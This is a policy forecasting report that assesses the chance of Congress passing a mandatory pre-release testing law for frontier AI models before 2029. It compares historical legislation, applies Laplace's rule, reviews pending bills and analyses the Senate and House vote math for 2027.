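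Congress has also not passed broad new safety or security rules after several major incidents in other industries. The Deepwater Horizon explosion of April 2010 killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in US history. The House passed a drilling bill that July, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2017 thieves took the personal data of about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax. Congress made credit freezes free but did not set a general standard for data security. After a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, a bipartisan rail safety bill passed a Senate committee but expired in January 2025 without a floor vote.

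Supporters had bills ready in most of these cases, so a drafted bill and a disaster are not enough to get a law passed. One difference is that regulators already had considerable power over mines, oil rigs and railways. After the oil spill, the Interior Department used its existing powers to tighten its drilling rules, which made a new law less urgent. The FDA could not do this in 1937. AI falls somewhere in between, since the administration's voluntary scheme and its order against Anthropic let members of Congress say that somebody is already dealing with the problem.

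A serious AI incident before 2029 would raise the chance of a mandate, perhaps by a lot, but the mining cases suggest that it would not guarantee one.

### Technology laws that passed and failed

Congress can move quickly against a technology company. Representatives introduced the bill that became the TikTok divestment law on 5 March 2024. It required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app's US business or lose access to American app stores. Congress attached it to a foreign aid package, and President Biden signed it on 24 April, 50 days after its introduction. The issue was older than the bill, since Trump had tried to force a sale in 2020. After returning to office in January 2025, Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement of the law.

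The TAKE IT DOWN Act took 11 months to become law. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced it in June 2024, and Trump signed it in May 2025 after the House approved it 409 to 2. It bans the publication of intimate images without the subject's consent, including AI-made ones, and gives online platforms 48 hours to remove them after a request. The first attempt to pass it failed in December 2024, when congressional leaders abandoned a large spending bill that contained it.

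Both laws dealt with one narrow harm and had few open opponents in Congress. Congress has still not passed a comprehensive privacy law, though the Federal Trade Commission asked it to legislate on online privacy in 2000. A House committee approved a broad privacy bill by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022, but neither chamber voted on it. A closer parallel to AI testing is the bill the House passed in September 2017 that would have required makers of self-driving cars to submit safety assessments. The Senate never took it up.

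The Kids Online Safety Act has come closer to becoming law. Its main provision is a "duty of care", which would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to children. Senators introduced it in February 2022, and the Senate passed it 91–3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it. In June 2026 the House passed its own package 267–117 without the duty of care, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) identified the competing Senate measure as the House package's main obstacle. A Senate committee unanimously approved the Senate version in August, according to Hagen (2026), in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*.

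Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reported that there was still no agreement two months later. The act had not become law by early December, and it will expire in January unless Congress passes it. Almost nobody in Congress opposes protecting children, but Tech Policy Press found that the parties disagreed over enforcement and preemption of state law. A testing mandate would raise both issues.

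Narrower proposals may do better. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported that a proposed amendment to the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 included a bill letting more victims of child abuse sue online platforms. Another bill on lawsuits over sexual deepfakes passed the Senate in January 2026 but had not received a House vote by mid-November. Passage by one chamber is therefore weaker evidence that a bill will become law than it may seem.

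Like the TikTok law, a testing mandate would affect very few companies, and supporters can defend it on national security grounds. But like the children's bill, it would impose an open-ended duty on American companies. The children's bill seems the better comparison overall, unless Congress limits the mandate to something narrow, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

### Divided government and long waits

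From January 2027 the president will face a Congress controlled by the other party. Between 1947 and 1990, Congress passed important laws almost as often under divided control as when one party held the presidency and both chambers. *Divided We Govern* (1991), by the Yale political scientist David Mayhew, lists 267 such laws. Congress passed about 11.7 of them per two-year term under divided control and about 12.8 under unified control.

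Sarah Binder, another political scientist, objected that Mayhew had counted only successes. If Congress faces more problems in some terms than in others, the same number of laws can mean different rates of failure. She used newspaper editorials to list the prominent issues of each Congress and calculated the share left unresolved. On this measure, divided government did make deadlock more common. In *Polarized We Govern?* (2014), she found that deadlock had grown over the decades and at times reached about three-quarters of the most prominent issues.

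Binder's measure suits this forecast better because the question is whether Congress will pass a law on one particular issue. If Congress resolves about a quarter of prominent issues in a bad term, 25% is a reasonable upper estimate of the probability of a testing mandate. The actual probability should be lower because Congress could resolve the issue another way, such as by requiring developers to publish safety plans.

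Congress has passed product review laws under divided government before. In five of the eight Congresses listed above, the party opposing the president held both chambers. Republican presidents Eisenhower and Ford signed the laws that Democratic Congresses passed in 1958, 1960 and 1976. But the parties were much less polarized then, and only the 2016 chemicals law is recent.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) offers an explanation for the long waits. Specialists work on a proposal for years, until a crisis or a change of government briefly gives it a chance of becoming law. If no proposal is ready then, the chance is usually lost. This fits the history of the drug laws well. Failed bills can be part of the preparation for a later law, so one Congress's failure to pass a bill may not be strong evidence that the next Congress will fail too.

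### Laplace's rule

A forecast of 0% would be too confident after only two attempts without a success. A standard formula from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of success on the next attempt as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of successes in n past attempts.

The rule starts from the assumption that every success rate between 0% and 100% is equally likely. Each failure makes high rates less likely. Two failures in a row would happen 1% of the time if the true rate were 90%, but 81% of the time if it were 10%. After n failures and no successes, each rate p gets a weight proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, and the weighted average of all the rates is 1/(n + 2).

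The 118th Congress ended without passing a testing mandate, and the 119th is about to end without one. Under Laplace's rule of succession, two failures give the next Congress a (0 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 25%, chance of passing one. Counting from 2015 gives six failures and a chance of 1/8, or 12.5%. The same formula works for the product-review laws.

| What is counted | Successes | Congresses | Estimate for the next Congress |
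|---|---|---|---|
| AI testing mandate, since 2023 | 0 | 2 | 25% |
| AI testing mandate, since 2017 | 0 | 5 | 14% |
| AI testing mandate, since 2015 | 0 | 6 | 12.5% |
| Review before sale for any product, since 1977 | 2 | 25 | 11% |
| Review before sale for any product, since 1927 | 8 | 50 | 17% |

In the first three rows, the estimate halves only because the starting date changes, not because the forecaster has learned anything new about Congress. There is a good case for the later date, since a Congress that never considered testing frontier models had no real chance to require it, and its failure to do so is weak evidence. But the later date leaves only two observations, so most of the 25% comes from the rule's initial assumption. With no observations, the rule gives 50%, which is far too high for almost any law someone might propose.

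Changing the unit of time matters less. If a forecaster counts the four years from 2023 to 2026 as four failures, the rule gives a 2/7 chance, or about 29%, of at least one success in the next two years. Counting by Congresses gives 25%.

The last two rows depend much less on the opening assumption because they use more data, but their cases are less similar to AI. A forecaster could therefore reasonably start with a probability of about 10% to 25% that the 120th Congress will pass such a statute. Two people who disagree within that range probably disagree about which reference class to use, and more arithmetic won't settle that. The text of the bills and who is willing to vote for them should matter more. A mandate by executive order or under existing law needs a separate estimate because none of these figures include it.

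## The bills on offer, and whether each would require testing

The FRONTIER Act is one of the most detailed AI bills in the current House, but its readers disagree about what kind of law it would be. Digital Policy Alert's *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), an entry in a database of technology rules, classifies it as a testing requirement. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, calls it "a visibility bill at heart". The answer to this report's question depends on details that neither label captures, such as whether testing must be finished before a model is released and what happens to a developer that skips it.

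Three of the proposals circulating in December 2026 would clearly require developers to submit models for testing or approval before release: the Hawley–Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act, Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Most of the others would require safety plans, audits or reports. None has passed either chamber. The bills now before Congress will expire on 3 January 2027, so their texts matter mainly as starting points for the next Congress.

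### Bills that would require testing

#### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in September 2025. It would set up an Energy Department programme to evaluate models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to submit these models for government testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

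According to ObjectSecurity, a cybersecurity company, the programme would combine standardized tests, some of them classified, with red-teaming. It would then report formally on risks such as losing control of the model or an adversary using it as a weapon. A developer that released a covered model without meeting its obligations would pay at least $1 million a day.

Those obligations are to take part in the programme and supply what it needs, including the model's weights, training data and architecture. The bill sets no standard that a model must meet, so a developer could release one that did badly in testing. The results would inform a plan for permanent federal oversight, due within 360 days. The bill's text, reproduced on Congress.wiki, requires that plan to recommend certification procedures and licensing requirements. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed licensing outright in 2023, but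 this bill would leave the decision to a later Congress.

The bill is less clear about whether the government must finish its tests before release. The ban on deployment depends on whether the developer has met its obligations, so a company that had submitted everything required might be able to launch before testing finished. The model question would still resolve Yes, because a duty to submit a model for tests is enough. The bill would less certainly meet the strict definition, but it probably would, since the programme exists to evaluate these models and could be running within months of enactment.

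The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligent AI, published a largely favourable review of the bill, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). The review's main criticism was that developers would owe the government nothing before they started training a model or using it internally. Developers, however, have reason to worry about having to give the government too much. A company's model weights are among its most valuable secrets, and anyone who stole the government's copy could run the model without having paid to train it. The bill does not displace state AI laws.

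#### The MONITOR Act

Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Its licensing system would go further than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Hashim and colleagues report that private verification organizations would carry out the evaluations and a regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the system. The bill would leave stronger state laws in force.

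A licensing law of this kind would satisfy both the strict and the broad definitions once in force. But no Republican has joined the bill, and OpenAI opposes giving regulators the final say over deployment.

#### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. A discussion draft followed within about two weeks. The sponsors have not introduced the bill and are still asking experts and committees for comments.

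Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the current frontier AI bills, even though it has no licensing system. Government evaluators would themselves test models before internal deployment as well as public release. Testing before internal deployment matters because a developer may use a new model to write code or run experiments for months before customers see it. Models would also have to meet government safety standards.

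The draft also covers liability and control over AI development, which a testing law could leave out. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities or how much computing and other resources went into them. It could also require "meaningful human oversight" of development, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. If negotiators dropped both parts to win votes but kept the tests, the law would still count as a mandate.

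*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a proposal that would let state legislatures pass stricter laws of their own. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it would leave Utah room to set its own safeguards. Maloy also argued that companies should have to show they had done their homework before their most powerful systems went into wide use. The release mentions civil penalties for violations.

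Hashim and colleagues mainly criticize the 18-month delay before most of the act takes effect, although the emergency power to halt a model would start almost at once. Because of that delay, an act signed in 2028 could satisfy the model question but not the strict definition. Companies will probably object more to the limits on capability growth than to the tests, because the limits would let a government office slow their research as well as their product launches.

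### Bills built on plans, audits and reports

#### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, joined by two more Republicans and two more Democrats, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. Its main safety provisions applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The draft also covered workforce training, AI education and sharing information about cyber threats.

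These companies would have had to publish a safety plan explaining how they judged whether a model posed a "catastrophic risk". Roll Call reported that the draft defined this as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The plan would also have had to describe the developer's risk thresholds, its security for model weights and its response to serious incidents. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day. The draft did not set up a system of government tests before release.

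The Trahan-Obernolte framework would have given CAISI more capacity to test models under voluntary agreements. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) proposed an authorized budget of $100 million a year, compared with a current appropriation of $15 million, and the power to pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money each year.

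Most of the criticism concerned the draft's effect on state laws. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use the models. Trahan's office said frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the wording could preempt all three.

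Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. The consumer group Public Citizen called the draft a "disastrous proposal", according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward*. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed up to then, but thought the preemption would make it do more harm than good as written. The libertarian Cato Institute flagged the draft's effects on free expression for closer examination.

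#### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan moved the frontier safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on 23 July.

The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

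| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety plan, register, and undergo an annual audit |
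| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Hire a licensed private body to assess safety continuously |

The lowest tier closes a gap in the June draft. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, so a well-funded laboratory that earned nothing from its frontier model could have been exempt from the safety rules. Under the July bill, such a laboratory would at least have to publish a report.

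The rules for safety plans come closest to a testing requirement. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a large developer's plan must cover all its frontier models. The plan must explain how the developer assesses whether each model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it reviews the results when deciding whether to release the model. The developer must follow its plan or face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

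This arguably amounts to a testing mandate, since a developer cannot review the results of an assessment it hasn't done. But "assessing" is looser than "testing". A developer might compare a new model with an older one, conclude on paper that the new one was no more dangerous, and treat that as its assessment. The bill does not list any tests that every developer must run, and it does not expressly forbid a release until the assessment is complete. The public report on a new model must include the results of any assessments, but the developer can publish it "before, or concurrently with" the release.

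Even if the statute alone did not count as a mandate, a final rule that required specific tests before release would. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for the plans. If the president signed the bill on 1 July 2027, the requirements would be due on 28 December 2027, more than a year before the January 2029 deadline.

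However, the Commerce Secretary would appoint this official, so the Trump administration would largely decide how strict the rules were. The rules might require little more than a description of what each company already does. Based on the statute alone, a forecaster might give about a one-in-three chance that a judge would answer Yes to the model question.

The audits are further from a testing requirement. Each year an outside auditor would check whether a large developer had followed its own plan. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make the auditor's payment depend on the findings. But a developer that promised weak tests in its plan and ran them would pass.

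The licensed private bodies, which the bill calls independent verification organizations, would judge whether the largest developers' plans and safeguards were good enough, and could demand access to records, staff and systems. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass with more risk than a less useful one could. They would report at least every six months, and a developer could release several models between reports.

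The independent assessment requirement would also start late, because the Under Secretary would first have to write licensing rules and approve at least one organization. The largest developers would then have a year to hire one. If the first licence came on 1 July 2028, the requirement would begin on 1 July 2029, after the deadline in the model question. The safety plans would be due sooner, a year after enactment, so a bill signed by 20 January 2028 would require them by 20 January 2029.

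According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Commerce Secretary would also have emergency powers to suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last up to 90 days, though the secretary could renew it on a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation would be a crime. The developer could demand a quick hearing and then go to court.

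The administration would gain an explicit power to stop a dangerous model, but the emergency procedure would become the only way for any federal body to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That might make it harder to issue another order like the one that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. The power would not create a testing requirement, since the secretary would use it only against particular models.

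The July bill would override less state law than the June draft. It would stop states from adding their own duties on incident reporting, outside audits and verification, and transparency about catastrophic risk. General laws, protections for minors and rules for people who use AI would remain.

The narrower wording helped win over at least one critic. In a press release carried by Capitol Releases, Bullock called FRONTIER "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", but said it still had flaws.

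#### Trahan's revision

Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, the day the SAFE AI Act outline came out. The revised bill would have a Commerce Department regulator set up a system of evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models. It no longer preempts stronger state laws. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, although Hashim and colleagues report that he and Trahan are still talking.

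Licensed private organizations would still do the checking. Hashim and colleagues call the revision the least prescriptive of the three main frontier bills because it contains no binding federal safety standards. It would count as a testing mandate only if developers had to complete an evaluation before releasing a model. A power to block a model would not be enough, because the government could use it even if developers had no general duty to test. The revised bill clearly meets the broad definition, but for now it is safer to assume that it does not meet the strict one.

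### Senate proposals still without bill text

The Senate's most prominent effort has come from three negotiators: John Thune, the Republican majority leader until January; Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They had not published a text by mid-September, so the details come from aides and lobbyists who spoke to reporters.

The draft would create a "duty of care" requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps. The government could also block certain unsafe models, and a developer could challenge a block in federal court. The bill would override state AI laws.

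A duty of care differs from a duty to test because it would let developers decide which tests to run and when. Most would probably run tests for their own protection, since a company that had never tested its model would struggle to show after a disaster that it had taken reasonable care. If the final bill contained only the duty of care and the power to block, it would meet the broad definition, but the model question would resolve No.

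The negotiators may go further. Stan reported that they mainly disagreed about who would run the safety tests, which suggests that they expected the bill to include some testing. Klobuchar said that any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. Cruz has said he would like a role for "independent judges", and described the talks as covering catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats. A testing duty limited to those dangers would still count, because it would apply to general-purpose models before release.

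Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, who is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee and in line to chair it in January, is not part of those talks. She published a six-point framework on 7 October that would have NIST set safety standards for frontier models, including open-source ones. The government and third parties would test the models "continuously", and independent auditors would check that developers complied with the standards, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

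A committee aide said that national security specialists could, for example, check whether a model helps design a biological or nuclear weapon, while a third party might be better placed to check whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. Developers would also have to disclose risks publicly and report safety incidents.

Cantwell's framework would make testing mandatory, but "continuous" testing would not necessarily start before release. If the first test could take place a month after launch, the framework would not satisfy either the strict definition or the model question. The penalties are also undecided. The aide said they could be civil or criminal, depending on the violation, and that the framework might become more than one bill.

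The White House and some Republicans in Congress have favoured voluntary standards and self-regulation. Earlier in 2026, Cantwell co-sponsored a bill by Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, that would write CAISI into law and have it develop voluntary testing standards (S. 3952). That bill would not require developers to do anything, so it meets neither definition.

### Bills that are about something other than testing

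Members of Congress have introduced many AI bills that could be mistaken for a testing mandate in a quick search. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Bills that only create or instruct a government office would not count as a testing mandate even if they passed. For example, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can develop later AI models without human help. That instruction would not require anyone to test a model before release.

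Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill in July that would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch". The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in an emergency, such as a loss of control. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking a switch and $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order.

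The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the same department, would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered. A developer would presumably have to check that its switch worked, but the bill's main requirements do not include testing for dangerous capabilities. The bill meets the broad definition because building the switch would be a new, binding safety duty.

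Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, introduced the AI Civil Rights Act (H.R. 6356) in December 2025. It would require a pre-deployment evaluation of algorithms that help decide matters such as who gets a job, a loan or a home, to check for discrimination and other harms to the people affected. This requirement depends on how someone uses the system, so the bill meets neither definition, though a forecaster searching bills for "pre-deployment evaluation" could easily count it by mistake.

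Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the ban would cover existing systems. The ban would impose a severe, binding safety duty, but it would not be a testing requirement. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

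### How the proposals compare

The table's last column assumes each measure becomes law in its current form and takes effect before the deadline. R, D and I stand for Republican, Democrat and independent.

| Proposal | Sponsors at launch | Stage reached | Main duty on developers | Definition met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | 1 R, 1 D | Introduced September 2025 | Submit models to a federal testing programme | Strict and broad |
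| MONITOR Act | 1 D | Announced 3 December 2026 | Obtain approval before release | Strict and broad |
| SAFE AI Act | 1 R, 2 D | Discussion draft | Let government evaluators test models before use or release | Strict and broad |
| Great American AI Act | 3 R, 3 D | Discussion draft, replaced in part by H.R. 9925 | Publish a safety plan | Broad only |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 3 R, 3 D | Introduced July 2026 and sent to committee | Follow a safety plan, publish reports and undergo audits | Broad, with an arguable case for strict |
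| FRONTIER Act, revised | 1 D | Text released 19 November 2026 | Undergo independent verification | Broad, strict unclear |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | 2 R, 1 D (negotiators) | No text by mid-September 2026 | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes | Broad, strict if testing is added |
| Cantwell framework | 1 D | Principles only | Undergo continuous testing and audits | Broad, strict if tests come before release |
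| Lieu–Moran shutdown bill | 1 R, 1 D | Introduced July 2026 | Build in a way to shut the model down | Broad only |
| AI Civil Rights Act (H.R. 6356) | Democrats | Introduced December 2025 | Check certain uses for discrimination | Neither |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 1 I, 1 D | Introduced September 2026 | Do not build prohibited systems | Broad only |

A bill will almost certainly need votes from both parties to pass the Senate, so the bipartisan proposals deserve the most weight. There are five, not counting the June draft. Two, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the SAFE AI Act, would require testing, but each had only one Republican backer at launch. The two with more Republican backers, H.R. 9925 and the Senate negotiators' draft, do not clearly require it. The Lieu–Moran bill does not require it at all.

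Congress could pass a frontier AI law that doesn't require testing, so a forecaster should estimate the chance of any such law separately from the chance that it would require testing. Plans and audits are an easier compromise, because companies already publish safety plans and several states already require such plans. Congress also settled for less than testing in the 1976 chemicals law.

But the proposals have become much stricter. In June, the leading House draft relied mainly on published plans. By December, the sponsors of three frontier bills wanted the government to be able to block a model, and two of those bills would clearly require testing or approval before release. Klobuchar and Cantwell, who will both be in the Senate majority, want mandatory testing, and at least one large developer accepts it in principle. If Congress passes a frontier AI law before 20 January 2029, the chance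 that it includes a requirement that meets the terms of the model question is perhaps 45%, and anything from 30% to 60% would be reasonable.

That estimate should change as soon as the new committees publish their texts, and small edits could change it a lot. H.R. 9925 would clearly require testing if a committee listed a minimum set of tests and required developers to finish them before deploying a model.

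## Votes, the veto and the calendar in Congress, 2027 to 2029

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, but they will still need Republican votes to pass almost any of these bills. They will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, counting two independents who sit with them. By 4 December they had won 260 of the 435 House seats, the largest majority for either party since the 1990 election (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). The last two seats are in Louisiana, which holds runoffs on 12 December (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*).

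### How many Republicans a bill needs

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260–262 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260–262 | 28–30 |

The table assumes that every member votes and every Democrat supports the bill. For each Democratic senator who votes no, the bill needs one more Republican, so a bill that lost ten Democrats would need 14 Republicans to end debate. An absent senator has the same effect as a no vote at that stage, because the bill needs 60 votes however many senators are present. An override takes two-thirds of those voting, so absences slightly lower the number of votes needed.

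The House should be the easier chamber. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat in line to be speaker, could lose 42 of his 260 members and still pass a bill without Republicans. In recent Congresses, majorities were so narrow that a handful of members could block a bill. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Jeffries cited Lori Trahan's work, which includes the FRONTIER Act, as an example of what his party was doing on AI.

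Finding four Republican votes in the Senate may be hard because several likely supporters are leaving. Susan Collins of Maine lost her seat, Bill Cassidy of Louisiana lost his primary, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina is retiring. Tillis had publicly rejected Trump's description of AI risk as a "hoax", although he wanted industry to write the first rules.

At least five of the Republicans who remain have backed some measure on frontier AI. Josh Hawley co-wrote a bill that would require testing. Todd Young's bill would make testing standards voluntary. John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating a draft that would override state laws. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that John Kennedy of Louisiana has a bill requiring a "kill switch" that companies would control. Only Hawley has clearly supported mandatory testing, so a bill requiring it would need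 at least three more Republicans to go beyond what they have proposed.

Sarah Binder, a political scientist who studies deadlock, told Stevenson in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* that rewriting a bill to win four Republicans might win a dozen or more. Few senators sit near the political centre, so the changes that persuade the fourth Republican may satisfy many others. If so, a bill will probably either fail with one or two Republican votes or pass comfortably. A comfortable majority would also put within reach the 11 Republican votes needed to override a veto.

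Democrats could instead change the 60-vote rule with only a simple majority. Binder doubts they will, since Trump could still veto the bill and a future Republican majority could use the new rule. Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, have proposed a smaller change, which Mesa describes in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*. Their proposal would keep the 60-vote rule for most bills but let bipartisan ones pass with a simple majority. That could greatly help a bill like Hawley's, depending on how the rule defined "bipartisan". But the proposal needs 67 votes, and Daines leaves the Senate in January.

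### Who will control the bills

Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland made AI regulation central to his campaign to replace Chuck Schumer of New York, the Senate Democrats' leader since 2017, according to Popli (2026), in *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*. Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, reported that his plan included mandatory, independent evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for developers and a ban on recursive self-improvement that could let AI agents escape human control.

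Schumer won the secret ballot on 1 December. His office had promised "comprehensive legislation" on AI and said he had been working on it for months with the incoming committee chairs, but it had not committed him to mandatory testing. He held forums on AI with company executives and researchers in 2023 and published a bipartisan roadmap in 2024, but no law regulating frontier developers followed. His party did not control the House then, however, and the public was much less alarmed about AI.

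Van Hollen's defeat makes the strongest possible Democratic bill a little less likely. It probably has less effect on whether Congress passes a law, since any leader would need votes from the same four Republicans and the same president's signature.

#### The proposed select committee

John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to both candidates on 19 November that the next majority leader should have a plan for AI regulation on the first day, including support for a "robust third-party evaluation ecosystem" (Hickenlooper's Senate office, 2026). He also suggested a select committee on AI, a temporary Senate panel that would work alongside the existing committees. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had made a similar proposal in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

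Van Hollen preferred a joint House-Senate committee. He also wanted the Senate to advance existing bipartisan AI bills while the new committee worked on longer-term rules. Democrats were still debating the quickest way to act, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026).

The case for a new Senate committee on AI is that nearly every existing committee handles some part of the subject. A bill on model testing could involve the Commerce, Homeland Security, Energy and Intelligence committees, none of which has enough staff who understand the technology. A single committee could hire specialists and settle disagreements among the others. But it would take months to set up, and the older committees would be unlikely to hand over their power to write bills.

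In 2007 House Democrats created a select committee on climate change that could hold hearings but could not send bills to the floor. The main climate bill went through the Energy and Commerce Committee instead, passed the House in 2009 and failed in the Senate. A select committee on AI would therefore be weak evidence that a mandate was coming unless the Senate let it write legislation.

#### The committee chairs

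Maria Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, which probably makes her the most important member of Congress on this question. Her October framework would make testing mandatory. Roll Call reported that she opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak, so she might accept overriding them in exchange for a strong one. Cruz, who chairs the committee now, will probably become its senior Republican, so the two would have to work together on a bipartisan bill.

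In the House, the FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Their senior Democrats are Frank Pallone of New Jersey and Zoe Lofgren of California. When the party wins a majority, it usually gives the chair to its senior member. Pallone fought the proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025 but has said less about frontier testing than about data privacy.

Lofgren's vote could be harder to win than one would expect from a Democrat. In 2024 she opposed California's SB 1047, a state bill that would have required frontier developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm, partly because she thought the science of testing was too undeveloped to support legal requirements. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Her objection would also apply to a federal law, though testing has improved since then and she may have changed her mind. She might prefer a bill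 that gave CAISI money and time to write standards before the testing requirement took effect. The model question allows for such a delay.

In September, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing leaders for a vote on their testing bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Thune, as majority leader, was working on his own draft. Control of the floor also passes to Schumer in January, so he can then schedule a vote on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill himself.

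### Federal duties in exchange for preemption

Most attempts at a deal have offered AI companies and Republicans preemption in return for the binding federal duties that many Democrats want. This trade has not worked so far, even though each side needs the other's votes and so has a reason to support a bill that contains both.

The first major attempt to block state AI laws was a budget bill the House passed in May 2025. It would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years and placed no new safety duties on developers. In the Senate, Cruz tied the ban to federal broadband money, partly to satisfy the rules for budget bills. He later negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, who then withdrew her support. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July, after objections from Democrats and from Republican governors and attorneys general.

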